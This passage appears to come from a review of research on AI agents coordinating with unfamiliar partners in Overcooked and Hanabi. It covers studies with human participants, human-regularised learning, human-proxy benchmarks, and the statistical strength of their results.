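In the successful experiments, the test partners mostly varied in ways that training had covered, such as speed or preferences. ICRL4AHT's hand-written partners differed more fundamentally from the training partners, and typically chose a different action from them in more than half of all situations. But differences in actions are a poor measure of how hard a partner is to adapt to. In *CooT*, the Coordination Transformer adapted to test partners whose actions, by one measure, were closer to a random policy's than to the training partners'. AD and DPT also failed to improve even with partners of the kind they had trained with.

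The experiments may also differ in whether training rewarded attention to the partner. The recurrent agents stored much more about their partners when they could assign those partners jobs. The Coordination Transformer learned from best responses chosen for their variety, so it would have predicted them badly if it had learned only a single routine. But Jing and colleagues drew partners at random from those that scored above a minimum. If one routine worked about as well with most of them, the networks could have predicted the recorded actions without learning much about the partner. Comparing the best responses to the 80 partners would show whether this happened.

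DPT also had no memory within an episode in ICRL4AHT, where an agent sees only a 5-by-5 area. Its record grew only at the end of each episode. During play it received only the current observation, so it could not remember a recipe or partner that had gone out of view a few steps earlier, although the expert it imitated had a memory. The Coordination Transformer did not have this problem because its kitchens were fully visible. But AD received every step as it happened and did no better than DPT overall, so poor memory cannot explain both failures.

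The recurrent agents, PIP, and the specialists trained by Ni and colleagues also learned by playing, which exposed them to the results of their own mistakes, whereas all the networks in ICRL4AHT learned from recordings. The Coordination Transformer shows that recordings can be enough, at least when the whole kitchen is visible. Training it on ICRL4AHT's data, once with the full view and once with the restricted one, would help distinguish between some of these explanations, especially if the researchers also measured the best response to every test partner.

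Jing and colleagues suggest trying language models on their benchmark, with the kitchen described in text. Such a model would start with some knowledge of kitchens and teammates, whereas AD and DPT had to learn everything from the recordings. This general knowledge may not be enough, however. In the cat-and-dog game of Hayler and colleagues, capable language models often chose an ambiguous signal even though a safe option was available.

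## Studies with human partners

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test whether an Overcooked agent works better with people after training with a model of human play. They compared an agent trained by self-play, one trained in a population of agents that learned together, and one trained with a network that imitates recorded human games. Each person played all five kitchens with only one agent, so each agent had about 20 human partners.

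The agent trained with the human model earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. The overall difference was statistically significant, but the test has 224 degrees of freedom for only 60 people, so it seems to count every game as an independent result. Games played by the same person with the same agent are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

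Carroll and colleagues also observed that, in Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for its soup while its partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, it acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots. In the ring, it kept to the shorter path when taking a plate to a finished soup, but tended to adapt to its partner's route when carrying onions.

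This agent's lead over the self-play agent was smaller with people than with the human proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup to the counter by the same path, even when its partner stood in the way. People could learn to keep that path clear, but the proxy could not learn during play. Human adaptation therefore helps rigid agents most, and testing them with a proxy underestimates how well they would do with people.

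The human model may also have helped by exposing the agent to more states, since it acts more randomly than a self-play partner. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the agent trained through population play did no better than the self-play agent. But population play tends to produce similar agents, so that result is weak evidence against the explanation. Gessler's later experiments with saved states make it more plausible than it seemed in 2019.

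### Twenty players from a board game club

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi with 20 members of a board game club who knew the game but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and without any information about either. Some decks are much harder than others, so they used each deck twice, with a different person and a different bot each time.

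People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. The other-play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two. This result would be very unlikely if the bots were equally good partners (p = 0.004).

The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but playing well with similar agents evidently did not prepare it to play with people. However, the study used one bot from each method, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

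These averages are not comparable with most other Hanabi scores, because Hu and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing its third life. The published figures set limits on what the averages would have been if lost games had scored zero, the usual rule. People finished 11 of their 20 games with the other-play bot without losing all their lives, so the average could have been at most

$$\frac{11 \times 25}{20} = 13.75.$$

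Under the usual rule, which scores a lost game as zero, the other-play bot would still have beaten the self-play bot, but it could not have averaged 15.75. Its 20 games totaled 315 points, and the nine lost games can have contributed at most 24 points each. The other 11 must have earned at least 99 points, or 4.95 per game averaged over all 20. The self-play bot lost all but three of its games, so its average under the usual rule would have been at most 3.75.

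### Fictitious co-play in one-minute rounds

Carroll's agent needed records of human play. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* tested whether a varied population of self-play agents could replace those records. Each of the 114 participants played 20 one-minute rounds of Overcooked with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. After every two rounds, they said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly.

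Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup on average and did at least as well as any other team in each kitchen. When the researchers removed the half-trained and untrained copies from the agent's training population, its score with people fell significantly, as it had with the human proxy.

The result is weaker evidence against using recorded human games than it might seem. The rival agent's training partner was a model of human play built from half of five recorded games per kitchen, whereas Carroll and colleagues had collected about sixteen games of similar length. A better human model might have made the rival a better partner. The researchers themselves suggest combining human models with a varied population.

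People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to every other partner. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck. The fictitious co-play agent moved more often than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that people blocked it less. It also split its work almost equally between two pots, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

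In one comparison, the number of soups delivered did not differ significantly between the agent trained with a human model and an agent trained by population play, but in their ratings people clearly preferred the one trained with the human model (p = 0.003).

### When people prefer the lower-scoring partner

People can even prefer partners that score lower. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), hand-written Hanabi agents had fallen slightly behind learned ones in performance, but the people who played with them still considered them better teammates. Many of the hand-written agents follow conventions that people already use, which presumably makes their hints easier to understand. Players who cannot tell why a partner gave a hint may dislike the game even if they score well.

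Jha and colleagues found a similar split in Overcooked. They recruited 80 people, 40 for the Counter Circuit kitchen and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played 200-step rounds with different agents in random order, then rated every partner on seven questions about things such as enjoyment, frustration and how well the partner adapted. Unlike the fictitious co-play and E3T agents, the cross-environment agents had not trained in these kitchens.

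Cross-environment agents delivered significantly more soup with people than fictitious co-play agents did, but less than E3T agents. People still rated the cross-environment agents as the most adaptable, consistent and enjoyable partners, and the least frustrating. The fine-tuned version, which had some extra practice in the test kitchen, was rated significantly higher overall than E3T. The answers to the seven questions were strongly correlated, so they are closer to one broad judgement of the partner than to seven separate findings.

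Cross-environment agents also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned a general habit of getting out of the way, which can slow them down and so reduce the score. An agent that adapts to its partner may also deliver less soup if the partner has a poor plan. Participants found E3T agents less adaptable, and these agents may have concentrated more on scoring.

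Collision counts can mislead, because an agent that stands still rarely walks into anyone. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by counting collisions per delivery. In their study, 40 people played one-minute rounds in all five classic kitchens without knowing which method had produced their partner. State blocking had the highest score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest rating for smooth cooperation. These results suggest that designers do not always have to choose between a high score and a partner that people like.

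The two measures can diverge because the score measures only what the team achieved. Suppose two teams each deliver five soups, but in one the person and the agent share the work, while in the other the agent cooks all five and the person tries to stay out of its way. The teams get the same score, but only the first agent has cooperated, and the second might fail in a kitchen where it needs help. The score also doesn't show how much of the adapting the person did. In Coordination Ring, for example, a rigid agent can keep delivering soup because its partner has given up and started walking the same way around the ring.

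Ratings also have weaknesses, since people may like a partner that is predictable or polite but contributes little, and a single question about preference does not show why they like it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents two questionnaires meant to measure perceived cooperation more systematically, using data from 409 people in three studies. In one of these, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a hand-written agent and two with a learned agent. The ratings of the human partner provide a useful baseline for those of the agents, and most of the Overcooked studies lack one.

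### Learning that stays close to human play

Some signals make sense to people without prior agreement. Someone who wants two objects can hold up two fingers, because the signal resembles its meaning. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, found that networks that use attention to process descriptions of observations and actions together are more likely to learn such signals. The resulting agents coordinated with people without training on human data.

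Many human conventions cannot be deduced from a game's rules, such as which of several hinted cards an experienced Hanabi player would play first. An agent can learn such habits from records of human play, but pure imitation also copies people's mistakes and does not prepare the agent for situations missing from the records. Reinforcement learning can correct both problems, but the agent may develop private conventions again unless training keeps it close to human habits.

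Human-regularised learning combines the two. The designer first trains a network to imitate human records, then improves the agent by reinforcement learning while penalising departures from the imitated policy. In one version, the agent chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(\tau^i, a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid \tau^i)\,\big],$$

where $Q$ is the estimated return after the history $\tau^i$, $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is the imitated policy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

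Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the agent can give two hints. The first has an estimated value of 20.0 points, and people would choose it 60% of the time. The second has an estimated value of 20.2 points, but people would choose it only 1% of the time. The penalty lowers these values to about 19.95 and 19.74, so the agent gives the first hint. If the second hint were worth 21 points, the agent would choose it despite the penalty. The agent therefore departs from human habits only when the gain is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

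### Beginners, experts and two Hanabi bots

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed test of this idea. It starts with about 235,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena, in which people averaged 15.88 points. A network trained to imitate these players predicted about 64% of human moves and scored 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself.

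This imitator mostly played like someone of average skill. To represent stronger players as well, the researchers let it simulate the consequences of each move before choosing, with several values of $\lambda$. A small $\lambda$ produced stronger but less typical play. Generating 250,000 games this way took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. The researchers then used the games to train a new model of human players with a range of skills.

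Their bot, piKL3, learned a best response to this new model, with a small penalty for unusual moves. During games with people, it also ran simulations before each move to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations. The comparison bot was a plain best response to the original imitator. It scored 23.19 with that imitator, which was so high for such a weak partner that Hu and colleagues suspected the bot had learned to exploit the imitator's flaws.

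The researchers then recruited 56 testers from forums, social media and Hanabi groups. Each tester played one game with each bot and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Random names and artificial delays made it hard to tell which partner was human. Lost games scored zero.

| Testers | Number | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
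| Newcomers | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| **All** | 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Both bots averaged higher scores than the human experts, but the lead is uncertain. piKL3's lead is 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if the games are treated as independent. The difference between the two bots is far too small to show that either is better.

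The results by skill level are more informative, although the groups are small. Experts did best with other experts, with whom they share a few well-known sets of conventions. Beginners seem to have found an expert harder to play with than either bot, perhaps because the expert relied on conventions they did not know. The bots had learned from a website with players of all levels, which would have suited them to beginners. The human partner would have ranked first if the study had recruited only experts, and last if it had recruited only beginners.

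Hu and colleagues suspected that piKL3 would do better than the plain best response with strong players, so they asked experts to play up to 20 games, alternating between the two bots. The experts knew which bot they had and earned 60 cents per point. With piKL3, they averaged 22.23 points over 113 games and reached the maximum of 25 in 32% of them. With the plain best response, they averaged 21.21 points over 111 games and reached the maximum in 23%. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.097 for the score and p = 0.058 for perfect games), so it remains unproven that the whole three-step method does better than a plain best response.

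Experts also scored several points more in these repeated games than expert testers had in single games with the same bots. With piKL3, they scored 22.23, compared with 19.29 in single games. The two groups and their payments differed, but some of the gain probably came from the experts learning how the bots played. The score from one game with a stranger may therefore underestimate how useful a bot would be as a regular partner.

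### A challenge with human proxies

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer human proxies as standard test partners for Hanabi. They built the proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. All the players used the H-Group conventions, a large collection of techniques that players learn and combine in different ways.

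The researchers used human-regularised learning here to build the test partners. They first trained imitators, then continued training them in self-play with the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi\big),$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The second term is zero when the new policy $\pi$ gives every action the same probability as the imitator and grows as the two diverge.

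Before this step, the two-player imitators lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, and the three-player imitators in 76% and 66%. Afterwards, all four proxies did so in fewer than 0.4% of games. They still predicted human moves nearly as well as the imitators, choosing the same move as the person 63% of the time with two players and about 44% with three. They gave hints about as often as people did and knew a similar amount about the cards they played.

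Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on a server so that nobody can train an agent with them. A team registers its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. It may train with only 3,079 released human games, 1,858 for two players and 1,221 for three. The table gives the average scores of the first agents tested, counting lost games as zero.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
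|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Human-regularised learning | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Human proxies among themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |

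Off-belief learning scored highest with two players, even though it uses no human data. Without the data limit, when the imitator could learn from the whole collection, the best response to it scored 22.59, more than off-belief learning. Human records therefore gave the best results when there were around a hundred thousand games, but about two thousand were too few for the methods tested. An unfair advantage may account for some of that 22.59, because the agent's training partner and the test proxies learned from the same games.

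Agents in the challenge must also predict moves in human games that they have not seen. The agent trained only by imitation predicted these moves best among those trained within the limit, but it scored lowest of all with the proxies. An agent can predict people's usual moves well and still be unable to recover when a game goes wrong.

Fictitious co-play, which did well with people in Overcooked, scored only 14.01. Dizdarević and colleagues think population methods may struggle in games with hidden information. But the agent came from a single training run with copies from 36 self-play runs, so a larger or more varied population might do better.

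DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, received the state of the game as text and had no special training for Hanabi. Giving it a description of the conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, but at least half of those games still ended with zero points. It had the highest average with three players, but it led human-regularised learning by only 0.6 points and played only 100 games. Its results are also weak evidence of how current language models, which are much more capable, would score.

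### What small samples and proxies can stand in for

The proxies learned from people who shared conventions and mostly played well. The released two-player games averaged 23.37 points, and the lowest score was 13, so none ended with the loss of all three lives. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* reports an average of 17 points for pairs of people on the same website. The testers in the study by Hu, Wu and colleagues averaged 14.54 with an expert they did not know. A high score with the proxies is therefore better evidence of how well an agent plays with experienced members of this community than of how well it plays with a beginner.

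An agent's score with a human proxy depends heavily on whom the proxy imitates. Level-4 off-belief agents scored 21.04 with these proxies but 16.76 with Clone Bot, the earlier proxy trained on games from Board Game Arena. The first score is 92% of what the new proxies score with each other, but the second is only 80% of what Clone Bot scores with a copy of itself.

Records of people who all know the same conventions also contain little information about how they treat a partner who does not. The proxies can react to unexpected moves, but people might react differently. For example, a person might ignore all later hints after one strange one, or start giving simpler hints. The checks on hint frequency and move prediction do not cover such cases because they used games between people or between proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need testing in live games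 with people.

Selection affected the human proxies in Overcooked too. Before training the proxies, Carroll and colleagues discarded recordings with very low scores, roughly those below what one person could earn alone. This removed players who may have lost interest, but also some of the weakest partners an agent could meet. The proxies still got stuck at times, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

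When one method led by a wide margin, tests with human proxies and tests with people usually ranked the same method first. Fictitious co-play and state blocking each came first with both kinds of partner in the studies that introduced them, and Carroll's human-model agent beat self-play with both. Proxies are less reliable for comparing methods that perform similarly, as Wang and colleagues' rankings in Counter Circuit showed.

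The Overcooked studies with people had 40 to 114 participants, most of whom played rounds of about a minute, which leaves little time to learn a partner's habits. Recruiting more people would make the results more precise but would not show how well the agents play with experts, or after a week of daily practice. Researchers could learn more from the same number of participants by recording their skill, having them play several games with each partner, and including another person among the partners. They would still need to ask participants which partner they preferred, because a proxy that reproduces a person's moves does not show whether that person would find a partner frustrating.
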